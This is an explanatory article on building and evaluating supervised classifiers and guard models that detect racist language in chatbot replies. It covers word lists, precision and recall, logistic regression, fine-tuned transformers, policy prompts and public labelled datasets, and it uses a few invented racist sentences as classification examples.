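# Supervised classifiers for detecting racist language in chatbot replies, and the training data they need

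## What the classifier is for, and how its success is measured

A supervised classifier for racist language is a program that classifies texts as racist or not racist, after learning the difference from examples that people have labelled. Social media companies use these classifiers to moderate posts, and chatbot developers can use them to check their chatbots' replies.

The classifier takes a text and returns a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for texts resembling the racist examples in its training data. The developer sets a threshold, and the program flags any text that scores above it. With the threshold at 0.5, a reply that scores 0.72 gets the label "racist" and a reply that scores 0.31 does not. The developer decides separately what to do with flagged replies and how much text to give the classifier. The reply "Yes, that's mostly true" looks harmless on its own,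 so a classifier that reads only the reply cannot detect that the user had asked whether some ethnic group is less intelligent than others.

### Racist talk and race-talk

Most of the difficulty lies in what the label covers. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), in *Let's Talk About Race*, use the word race-talk for any talk in which race figures, including history, culture and dialect, and point out that racist talk is only a part of it. Four invented chatbot replies show the range:

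- "People of that race are dirty, and nobody should hire them."
- "Asian employees are wonderfully hard-working, though they rarely make natural leaders."
- "Your manager told you that Black people are lazy. That was a racist remark, and you can report it."
- "Under segregation, many southern US cities made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus."

All four are race-talk, but only the insult and the remark about Asian employees are racist. Researchers usually train on labels for hate speech or toxicity, which would divide the four differently. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for a group identity such as race, religion or gender. This definition plainly covers the insult, but perhaps not the courteous remark about Asian employees. Toxicity is broader and vaguer, covering rude or harmful language of any sort. "Only an idiot boils pasta that long" is mildly toxic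 even though it has nothing to do with race, while the remark about Asian employees contains no rude words.

Psychologists use the term racial microaggressions for small, often unintended slights that rest on a stereotype. In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) contrast them with hate speech, which they describe as deliberate, explicit and less dependent on context. In one post they collected, someone asked why all Black people are so good at sports and supposed that they must be "naturally athletic". All six Black participants in the labelling workshop marked the post as a microaggression, although on the surface it is a compliment.

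Broad labels can also hide how well a classifier detects racism. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, uses a set of 16,672 tweets, of which 1,976 were labeled "racism" and 3,423 "sexism". Following earlier work, the researchers merged the two into a single "hateful" class. In another of their sets, the merged class contains 1,430 tweets of hate speech and 19,190 that are only offensive. A classifier that caught every tweet that is only offensive and none of the hate speech would still find 93% of that class.

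A classifier may also wrongly flag people who describe or rebut racism, because they tend to repeat the words they object to. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can tell using a phrase from mentioning it, a distinction drawn from philosophy. They used 1,826 pairs, each made up of a statement of hate or misinformation and a reply that countered it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. On the hate speech pairs, the "identity attack" score of Perspective, a widely used toxicity service, flagged 21% of the rebuttals as hateful and missed 33% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, a strong model at the time but long since overtaken, flagged 9% and missed 20%. The targets included Muslims, Jews and women, so these figures cover hate speech in general, not just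 racism.

The same thing happens to real posts. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) found that five moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts on a neighbourhood-based social network in which users described being targets of racism, as did human users. Even words about racism are a poor sign that a post is racist. In *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a corpus of Arabic Facebook posts spanning a decade, one word meaning "racist" accounts for a quarter of the 96,729 matches for racism-related terms, and people usually use it to accuse somebody or to complain.

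### Why word lists were the default, and why they fail

Around 2017, the usual safeguard in a chatbot was a list of forbidden words. Schlesinger and colleagues report that bot developers could hardly believe Microsoft had apparently released its chatbot Tay without one the year before. Such lists appealed to developers because they were easy to add. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes the bot-maker Parker Higgins, who said of stopping a bot from uttering slurs, "You just add one more line."

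The list that Schlesinger and colleagues look at most closely is wordfilter, free software that Darius Kazemi wrote for Twitter bots. Kazemi (2013), in *New npm package for bot-makers*, describes its contents as words he would never say, chiefly racist, sexist and ableist ones. He left out ordinary swear words. The program rejects any text that contains a listed string, even inside a longer word, so it catches new compound slurs without an update to the list. It also rejects text containing "Pakistan", because the name begins with a slur against South Asians. Kazemi accepted this, writing that he would give up a few words like "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to avoid misses.

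This tradeoff makes sense for a hobby bot that posts random scraps of text, since nobody needs any particular post, but it makes less sense for a chatbot that has to answer questions. Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is "an entire country", and that a bot unable to name it makes the country and its diaspora invisible.

In 2018 Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reported that Zo, Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy, but responded to "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by refusing to discuss religion or politics. Zo also ended the topic when a user mentioned a bar mitzvah, but not when a user mentioned church. Microsoft declined to explain these reactions. Zo may have used something more elaborate than a word list, but it behaved like one, reacting to a single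 word regardless of the rest of the message.

Word lists also miss some offensive output. In an interview with Boing Boing (2016), Dubbin, who made the Twitter bot Olivia Taters, described adding filters only for the bot to produce something that got past them. Dubbin deleted the offensive tweets by hand, which is feasible for a small bot but not for one that posts thousands of messages an hour. Schlesinger and colleagues give a subtler example. They told the chatbot Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked what it thought. Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an Indigenous people from the southeast of North America. No list would ban that word, but Schlesinger and colleagues found the answer racist because it treated thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable.

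These cases reflect a more general argument that removing words does not remove racism. People avoid certain words because they know the history of harm behind them, and a list of words leaves that history out. A word's meaning can also depend on who says it. Schlesinger and colleagues cite the novelist Gloria Naylor, who recalled Black relatives taking a slur that white people used to degrade them and making it a name for the complicated people they knew themselves to be. Naylor added that if white people had stopped saying the slur, her relatives would not have believed it was gone from white minds. Schlesinger and colleagues also give an example that does not involve language. Amazon introduced one-day delivery almost exclusively in white neighbourhoods of major US cities, although the company said that race played no part in its algorithm.

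This is a convincing case against relying on lists, but a list does block the exact strings on it, which may be worth having for a slur with no innocent use. The argument also applies to classifiers. In a discussion among bot-makers that Autostraddle published, one participant argued that harm comes from the intention behind words, which a program cannot reliably infer from the words themselves. A classifier can use more information than a list, including the whole sentence and the messages before it, but that information is still only text.

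### Where a classifier can act

A developer can use a classifier to filter the text used to train a chatbot's language model, evaluate the finished model before release, screen each reply before the user sees it, or trigger a rewrite of any reply it flags.

Cleaning training data comes earliest, and its mistakes are the hardest to notice afterwards. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches to harmful training text, including toxicity classifiers, word lists and blocked websites. They then ran several filters over web pages that mention identifiable people. For the two classifiers that output a probability, they removed sentences scoring 0.8 or more. Every classifier removed under 1% of the mentions, but the classifiers disagreed about which sentences to remove. One flagged only 35.8% of the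 sentences that another flagged.

The two word lists in the same test differed even more in what they caught. One matched mostly sexual terms. The other's most common matches included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in any history of the United States. That list removed 0.9% of mentions of women of post-colonial origin (a category that includes African Americans) and 0.5% of mentions of Western women. The classifiers showed no such gap by origin, though they too removed more mentions of women than of men.

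A developer can grade a model by sending it a fixed set of prompts and using the classifier to count the racist replies. Users don't see these replies, but the classifier's errors affect the model's grade. The classifier can also screen replies in live use. If it flags a reply, the system withholds it, tries again or sends a stock refusal. A wrong flag can leave a user who asked about segregation without an answer.

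A rewrite is gentler because the user still receives a reply. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor (2024) uses a similar approach for posts that people write. When its software detects a message likely to break the rules, it shows the writer a reminder, in some cases with a version reworded by an AI model. In 2023, by the company's own count, 36% of the people who got a reminder revised or withheld their message, and 26% of those who saw an AI rewording adopted it. These figures cover unkind posts of every sort. They also depend on a human author who can reject the suggestion. A chatbot's reply has no such author, so a clumsy rewrite of a correct history answer would go straight to the user.

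### Counting the errors

A classifier's errors are either false positives, which are texts it flags that are not racist, or false negatives, which are racist texts it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are racist, and recall is the share of racist texts that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low.

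Suppose that a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are racist, and that one classifier scores them all. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Racist, flagged | Racist, missed (false negatives) | Not racist, flagged (false positives) | Not racist, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94 | 6 | 180 | 720 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
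| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 10 | 890 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Every row uses the same classifier with a different threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids flagging 35 non-racist replies but lets 25 more racist ones through. Lowering it to 0.3 catches more racist replies but also flags more non-racist ones, so that about two in three flags are wrong. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better classifier. Kazemi made a similar trade-off when he gave up "Pakistan", which raised recall but lowered precision.

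F1 is highest here at a threshold of 0.5, but that is no reason to choose it, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and a developer may care much more about one of them. If a flag only triggers a light rewrite, 0.3 could be tolerable. If a flag blocks the reply, the 180 replies wrongly blocked at 0.3 would make the chatbot nearly as frustrating as Zo. For a developer who used the classifier for grading, the reported rate would also depend on the threshold. The true rate is 10%, but a threshold of 0.5 gives 12.5% (125 flags) and a threshold of 0.8 gives 6.5%.

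Accuracy, the share of all texts labelled correctly, is a worse guide than any of these. In the example it is highest at 0.8, where the classifier misses 45 out of 100 racist replies, and a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Precision also has a weakness, because it falls when racist replies become rarer, even if the classifier has not changed.

A classifier can also score well by relying on misleading patterns in its training data. Schlesinger and colleagues recall a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals but had learned to treat patients with asthma as low risk. These patients were actually at high risk, but those in the records survived because hospitals always admitted them.

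Similar doubts apply to a good result on racism itself. Gunturi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate microaggressions against Black people from Black users' reports of experiencing them, using posts from a collection of 2,000 microaggressions and 1,264 reports. A fine-tuned language model, RoBERTa, reached a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.950 and an F1 of 0.934. The best of the older methods, which counted short word sequences, reached an F1 of 0.749. So software can learn much of the difference between a racist remark and a complaint about one, and it does better when it uses the context of words.

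But the researchers found the reports by searching for phrases such as "As a black woman" and the microaggressions by searching for phrases such as "black people", largely in different forums. The words "friend", "job" and "office" were among those that pointed the model towards a report, while "why" pointed it towards a microaggression. Some of the 0.934 may therefore reflect how well the model distinguishes first-person stories from questions, and a chatbot's answer about history is neither of these.

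## How a racism classifier is trained and assigns labels

Training starts with texts that annotators have labelled 1 for racist or 0 for not racist. A program scores each text, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The programs have changed completely since the early 2000s, but the steps around them have stayed much the same.

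### From labelled texts to a score

Before training, the developer divides the pairs into three sets. The program learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare versions of the program and choose a threshold, then uses the test set once, at the end, to estimate how well the classifier will do on new text. The developer keeps the sets apart because a program with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training texts and still misclassify new ones. The estimate becomes unreliable if the test set contains near-copies of training texts, or if the developer tries many versions on it and keeps the best.

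The classifier needs each text as a list of numbers. The simplest list gives the number of times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the text. Researchers call this a bag of words because it discards word order. They can also count bigrams and trigrams (runs of two or three words), or runs of three letters, which help detect some misspelled slurs.

Logistic regression is the plainest classifier for such counts. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

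p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight, b is a constant, and p is the score. A total of z = 0 gives a score of 0.5.

Suppose training produced b = −2.0 and these weights: "dirty" 2.4, "lazy" 2.2, "black" 0.9, "asian" 0.7, "people" 0.4, "report" −0.6, "wonderfully" −0.8, and zero for every other word. The numbers are invented, but "lazy" could easily get a high weight from training on social media posts about ethnic groups, where it would appear mostly in insults. With these values, the four invented chatbot replies from the previous section score as follows.

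| Reply | Correct label | Sum of word weights | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of that race are dirty, and nobody should hire them | Racist | 0.4 + 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Asian employees are wonderfully hard-working but rarely natural leaders | Racist | 0.7 − 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| Your manager's remark that Black people are lazy was racist, and you can report it | Not racist | 0.9 + 0.4 + 2.2 − 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
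| Segregated cities made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus | Not racist | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly flags the insult and not the history lesson, but it also flags the reply that supports a victim of racism and misses the courteous generalisation about Asian employees. Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors, because the supportive reply scores higher than the insult and the courteous generalisation scores lowest of all. Any threshold low enough to catch the generalisation would flag all four replies. The word counts for the supportive reply include "lazy" and "black" but do not show that it condemns the remark it repeats.

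The weights come from minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, here with class weights c₁ for racist texts and c₀ for the rest:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [c₁ × y × ln p + c₀ × (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

N is the number of training texts and y is the label. A racist text adds −c₁ × ln p to the sum. This term is close to zero when the score p is near 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. With both class weights set to 1, the insult adds 0.37 and the generalisation about Asian employees adds 2.22.

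Class weights matter because racist texts are usually a minority, and a classifier can reach a fairly low loss by giving every text a low score. Each class's weight is commonly set to the total number of texts divided by twice the number in that class. With 924 racist texts and 4,500 others, the weights are 2.94 and 0.60, so a missed racist text adds almost five times as much to the loss as an equally bad mistake on a harmless one.

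Training adjusts the word weights in many small steps. For each text, the program changes the weight of every word in it by an amount proportional to the error y − p, the label minus the predicted probability. For the generalisation about Asian employees, the error is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, so the next step raises the weights of all its words, including "asian". After enough such examples, the word "asian" alone makes the classifier more likely to flag harmless sentences. Adding subtle racist examples to the training set can therefore increase false positives, unless the developer also adds harmless sentences containing the same words.

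In *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*, Warner and Hirschberg (2012) trained a classifier to detect antisemitic paragraphs. It wrongly flagged the question "What do knowledgeable jews say?", and they concluded that training it on additional harmless text containing the word "jews" would fix the error. Their best version relied on 13 words. The strongest was "television", because conspiracy theories about television were common in their material. This version reached an F1 of 0.63, the same score two of their annotators got against the corrected labels.

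After training, the developer scores the validation set and chooses a threshold by weighing false positives against false negatives. The developer should also check calibration, meaning whether the scores work as probabilities. For example, about 70% of the texts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.7 are racist. Class weights disrupt calibration because they inflate the predicted odds of the rarer class. With the class weights above, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only about 17%. The usual fix is to fit a second model on the validation set, p′ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × z + c))), which learns only a and c. As long as a is positive, this changes the scores but not their order, so the supportive reply would still score higher than the insult.

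Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on validation texts of which 17% are racist, but only 1% of a chatbot's replies are racist. A reply that scores 0.5 then has roughly a 5% probability of being racist, even if the racist replies resemble the racist validation texts and the harmless replies resemble the harmless ones.

### Word-feature classifiers, 2004 to 2016

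In the early 2000s, web filters relied on keywords or on people who labelled sites by hand. Greevy and Smeaton (2004) argued in *Classifying racist texts using a support vector machine* that indicator words were not enough to identify a racist page, and trained a classifier instead. A support vector machine (SVM) treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and places the boundary between the classes where the gap on either side is widest.

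Greevy and Smeaton used equal numbers of racist and non-racist web pages. As they increased the training set from 200 to 800 pages, recall rose from 80% to 87%, with a final precision of 92.55%. With bigrams, the classifier's flags were more reliable, but it caught no more than 75% of the racist pages. The largest test set had 100 pages of each kind, so the classifier caught 87 racist pages and wrongly flagged 7 non-racist ones. This is a good result on a balanced set, but if only one page in a hundred were racist, the same error rates would mean that about eight in nine flags were wrong.

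Kwok and Wang's *Locate the Hate* (2013) moved to tweets about Black people and reached an average accuracy of 76%. *Demographic Word Embeddings for Racism Detection on Twitter* (Hasanuzzaman, Dias and Way, 2017) describes Kwok and Wang's method as naive Bayes on single words. Such a classifier calculates the ratio of each word's frequency in racist tweets to its frequency in other tweets, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The result is again a weighted sum, but the weights come directly from word counts. Kwok and Wang took their racist tweets from accounts that described themselves as racist or that news outlets had identified as such. This reduced the labelling work, but a program trained on such labels may learn the habits of particular accounts along with the racism.

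*The Automated Detection of Racist Discourse in Dutch Social Media* (2016) reports the most informative of the early experiments. Tulkens, Hilte and colleagues collected comments from the social media pages of two Belgian organisations, one anti-Islamic and one right-wing. Of their 5,424 training comments, 924 were racist, the proportions used in the class-weight example above. They trained SVMs with class weights on several kinds of features and tested them on 607 later comments from the same pages and on 1,138 comments from a newspaper's page. They also used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the training set into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The table gives F1 for the racist class.

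| Features | Number of features | Cross-validation | Same pages, later comments | Newspaper comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 14,443 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Word trigrams | 124,765 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter trigrams | 11,509 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Style (punctuation, word length, emoticons and so on) | 167 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Racism dictionary | 16 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| All except single words | 136,525 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

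The dictionary's sixteen features did better than a set of 136,525 features that included trigrams. The average comment had fewer than eight words, so most trigrams in a new comment had never occurred in the training set, and the classifier had no useful weight for them. The dictionary avoided this problem by grouping 3,532 words into ten categories, such as nationality, religion, crime and disease. Each category had a list of negative words, and five, including nationality and religion, also had a neutral list. The classifier then had to learn only how much each list mattered. The dictionary also used wildcards, one of which matched any word that put a prefix in front of "moslim", because such compounds were almost always insults in these comments. The plain word went into a neutral list.

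The annotators drew up the dictionary from the training comments, so it was also a form of labelled data. They had read test comments before they cleaned the final lists, which Tulkens and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them unconsciously.

On the newspaper comments, the dictionary classifier had a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.30, so seven in ten flags were wrong. Racism in these comments was more guarded. One commenter praised a Tunisian friend's "super" family before calling a relationship with a Muslim almost impossible. The researchers proposed the classifier as an early warning for moderators, who would discard the false positives, and never meant it to delete comments by itself.

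Greevy and Smeaton's much higher scores came from an easier task, with longer texts and balanced classes. Tulkens and colleagues report that the material also included 500 anti-racist pages, which made it harder to classify because such pages quote slurs and racist phrases to condemn them. They also cite work on about two million Yahoo comments, in which a classifier using only letter sequences reached an F1 of 0.77 for abusive language, and they attribute the difference from their own results to the amount of labelled data. The early classifiers relied heavily on labelled texts because a word absent from those texts had no weight unless somebody had put it in a dictionary.

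All these scores are now history, and nobody should take them as a guide to what current classifiers can do.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Hasanuzzaman and colleagues used unlabelled tweets to compensate for the shortage of labelled ones. They learned word embeddings from 17.2 million tweets containing a slur or a racist phrase and 41.3 million others. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a program learns by predicting which words occur near each other, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The researchers then trained an SVM on labelled tweets. The labelled set had 7,358 tweets, 44% of them racist, and the F1 score reached 76.3%. The embeddings also used each author's estimated age, gender and country, which improved the result but would help little with chatbot replies, because a chatbot has no age, gender or country.

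Embeddings of this kind give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, computes a new list for each word based on its context. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers updates the numbers for every token using all the other tokens. The word "lazy" can therefore get different numbers in an insult and in a sentence that calls the insult racist.

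During pretraining, a transformer such as RoBERTa repeatedly fills in words hidden from ordinary text. This needs enormous amounts of text but no labels. The developer then adds a classification layer on top. This layer takes the numbers that the network has computed for the whole text, forms a weighted sum zₖ for each class k, and turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

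With two classes, the softmax formula is equivalent to the logistic formula. The classification layer starts with random weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples, usually adjusting the pretrained network slightly as well. If the network represents a text by 1,024 numbers, the simplest layer for three classes has only 3,075 weights. Most of the classifier's knowledge of language comes from pretraining, which is why fine-tuning can work well with only a few thousand labels.

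Dávila Gordillo, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2024) describe the full procedure in *Machines Do See Color*. They wanted to find racism against Indigenous people in tweets from Ecuador, and to separate overt racism, such as slurs, from covert racism, which presents Indigenous people as inferior in sanitised language. Their labelled set had 2,187 non-racist, 1,035 covertly racist and 501 overtly racist tweets.

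The researchers started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Facebook. It lacked tokens for some Ecuadorian insults and had learned the wrong meaning for others. For example, "longo" is a derogatory word in Ecuador, but in the pretraining text it appeared only as the Portuguese word for "long". The researchers added 20 tokens, initialised each with the average embedding of similar insults, and continued pretraining on 1.7 million unlabelled tweets. They then fine-tuned the model in four passes through the labelled tweets, using a low learning rate. To make the results depend less on any one split of the data, they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times and averaged the scores.

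| Classifier | F1, not racist | F1, covert racism | F1, overt racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.839 | 0.407 | 0.748 |
| SVM on words | 0.862 | 0.514 | 0.789 |
| Neural network with fixed embeddings | 0.857 | 0.569 | 0.775 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.876 | 0.733 | 0.771 |
| XLM-RoBERTa with further pretraining | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

The SVM slightly outscored the standard XLM-RoBERTa on overt racism, because slurs can be found by counting words. Covert racism depends more on context, and there XLM-RoBERTa raised F1 from 0.514 to 0.733. Further pretraining on local text added about another seven points. Performance on covert racism matters most for a chatbot's developer, since a modern chatbot is more likely to produce a polite generalisation than a slur.

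These figures come from tweets collected in the same way as the training tweets, two-thirds of them by searching for particular words. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues also ran the classifier on a corpus of 143,733 tweets and labelled a sample of the tweets it had classified. Of 133 tweets that the classifier marked as covertly racist, 92 were covertly racist and 40 were not racist. Its precision was therefore 69%, compared with 80% in cross-validation.

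Fine-tuned transformers need fewer labels than word-count models, but the labels determine what they classify as racism. This classifier was trained on texts that two trained coders had labeled for racism against Indigenous Ecuadorians. A developer would have to label new texts and retrain it to apply it to another group or to change what counts as covert racism.

### Guard models and policy prompts

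A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether messages to or from a chatbot break a content policy. Many guard models take a policy prompt as part of their input, so a developer can change the definition of what is forbidden by editing the prompt.

Later classifiers followed the design of *Llama Guard*, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built at Meta. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the number of the category. In one of the paper's examples, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is labelled safe, but the chatbot's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is labelled unsafe.

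A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the answer as a score and set a threshold on it. Llama Guard's own policy puts racism in a broad category, "Violence & Hate", together with incitement to violence and hatred of other groups. A developer who only wants to detect racism can put a single, narrower category in the prompt.

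Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses a question that begins its answer with "Yes" or "No". The prompt for hate speech asks whether the reply breaks a rule against content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on race, gender, religion and other attributes. The score comes from the log-likelihoods (LL) of the two answers:

p = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the rest going to other tokens. Google's evaluation used the default values T = 1 and α = 0, which give a score of 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33. Raising T or α moves the score towards 0.5. At the default values, the formula is again the logistic function, with z equal to LL(Yes) − LL(No). A billion-parameter network computes this z, whereas logistic regression computes z by adding up a few word weights.

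The label a guard model assigns can depend on how its policy is worded. A courteous generalisation about Asian employees does not obviously promote hate, so a model that doesn't flag it may be correctly applying a policy against promoting hate. ShieldGemma's fuller definition covers belittling people on the basis of race but allows positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear whether it covers flattering stereotypes. A developer who wants to catch these stereotypes has to name them in the policy.

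Later guard models differ mainly in where the policy sits and what the model returns.

| Guard model | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Predefined categories | Whether the user's message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal |
| Qwen3Guard | Built in | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Written by the developer | Reasoning, then a verdict |
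| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Default or written by the developer | A verdict, with or without reasoning |

*ShieldGemma* criticises WildGuard for returning only a yes-or-no judgement, with no threshold for developers to adjust. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is a coarse substitute for a threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares several current models, scores Qwen3Guard once counting that label as a violation and once not. OpenAI's moderation service, whose newer model is called omni-moderation, takes the older approach. According to Inan and colleagues, the 2023 version returned a probability for each of eleven categories, including hate, under a policy that users could not change.

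OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy from the developer. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the policy goes into one message and the conversation into another, and that the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer in a separate channel. Because the reasoning comes first, the verdict is no longer the first token, and a developer who wants a score has to extract it from the final answer. Mistral's small Shieldstral model also takes a written policy. By contrast, the guard model that *Iris Content Guard* introduces learned a policy in training and receives none when in use.

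Results are mixed on whether reasoning helps a classifier apply a long policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 on a range of custom policies, none of them about racism. With reasoning on, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for a policy about games and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for one about film. A developer could not have predicted this from the policies and would need labelled examples to test whether reasoning helps.

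### The labels that a policy prompt still needs

Guard models are trained on labeled examples before a developer writes a policy for them. Inan and colleagues had a team of experts label 13,997 prompts and replies. Google generated most of ShieldGemma's examples with a language model, but still had three people label each of 15,000 examples, and used 10,500 of those for training. It then made more training examples by swapping identity terms, such as replacing "Japanese" with another ethnicity, while keeping the label. This was meant to discourage the model from treating the mention of particular groups as a sign of harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes PolyGuard, which was trained on a much larger set of 1.91 million pairs of prompts and replies for use in 17 languages.

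Even the ability to follow a policy comes from labelled examples. During Llama Guard's training, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the text's label to "safe". The same text then had different correct labels under different policies, and the model could get both right only by using the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) extends this idea by pairing its training data with varied policies and changing the labels to match.

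Researchers disagree about how far a new policy can change how a trained guard model labels text. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and two to four labelled examples per category. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856.

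Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from a Llama Guard model in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, which used 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the model's F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, and most of Bluesky's categories concern sexual or violent material, so the result is weak evidence about detecting racism. It does show that a guard model can keep applying the policy it learned in training even when given another.

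General-purpose models were easier to steer. They flagged far too much when given only category names, and detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags. The best of them, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with past decisions as examples. Using examples cost about three times as much on the commercial models and made the open models more than six times slower, which matters if a user is waiting for a chatbot's reply.

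In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) provide the best evidence that a written policy is not enough. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, the definitions from HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 58.9%. They then had a stronger model study the smaller model's errors on 480 labelled posts and write ten additional rules, using 200 more posts to choose between versions. Each rule stated when it did not apply, and exceptions came before prohibitions so that the model would check for a harmless explanation first. On 500 new posts, macro-F1 rose to 68.4% without retraining, about the same as earlier researchers had achieved by fine-tuning a transformer on the whole HateXplain training set.

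With the extra rules, the model also wrongly flagged fewer of the non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, 17% instead of 41%. On a second collection, which contains more implied stereotypes, the original policy missed too much hate speech, and the new rules made the model stricter. Macro-F1 rose from 69.5% to 73.7%, but the model wrongly flagged 5 of the 27 non-hateful posts that mentioned a protected group, up from 2. Both original policies looked reasonable, and only testing on labelled posts showed that the first flagged too many posts and the second too few.

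Setting a threshold also requires labelled text. *ShieldGemma* reports F1 at the best threshold for each test set, and a developer can find that threshold only with labelled text from the setting in question. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a developer needs around 250 racist replies. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are racist, the developer would have to label about 25,000 randomly chosen replies to find that many.

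## What the labelled training data must contain

Developers can start from public labelled datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 of them in 36 languages. Few resemble a chatbot's replies, since more than half draw on Twitter (now X) and others on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit or the comment sections of news sites. In 34 of the datasets, the only label is a yes-or-no judgement about hate or abuse, so a developer would have to reread everything to find the racist texts. Audits of the most popular datasets have also found faults that carry over to any classifier trained on them.

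### The main datasets

The best-known set, from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), labels tweets as racist, sexist or neither. It is the only set in the table below with a label for racism itself. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) separated hate speech from language that is merely offensive. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) used mostly random tweets.

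Later datasets have more detailed labels. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, had annotators name the group a post targets and write the stereotype it implies. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had annotators highlight the words that justified the label. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. *Rating the Raters* (2026) builds on their data.

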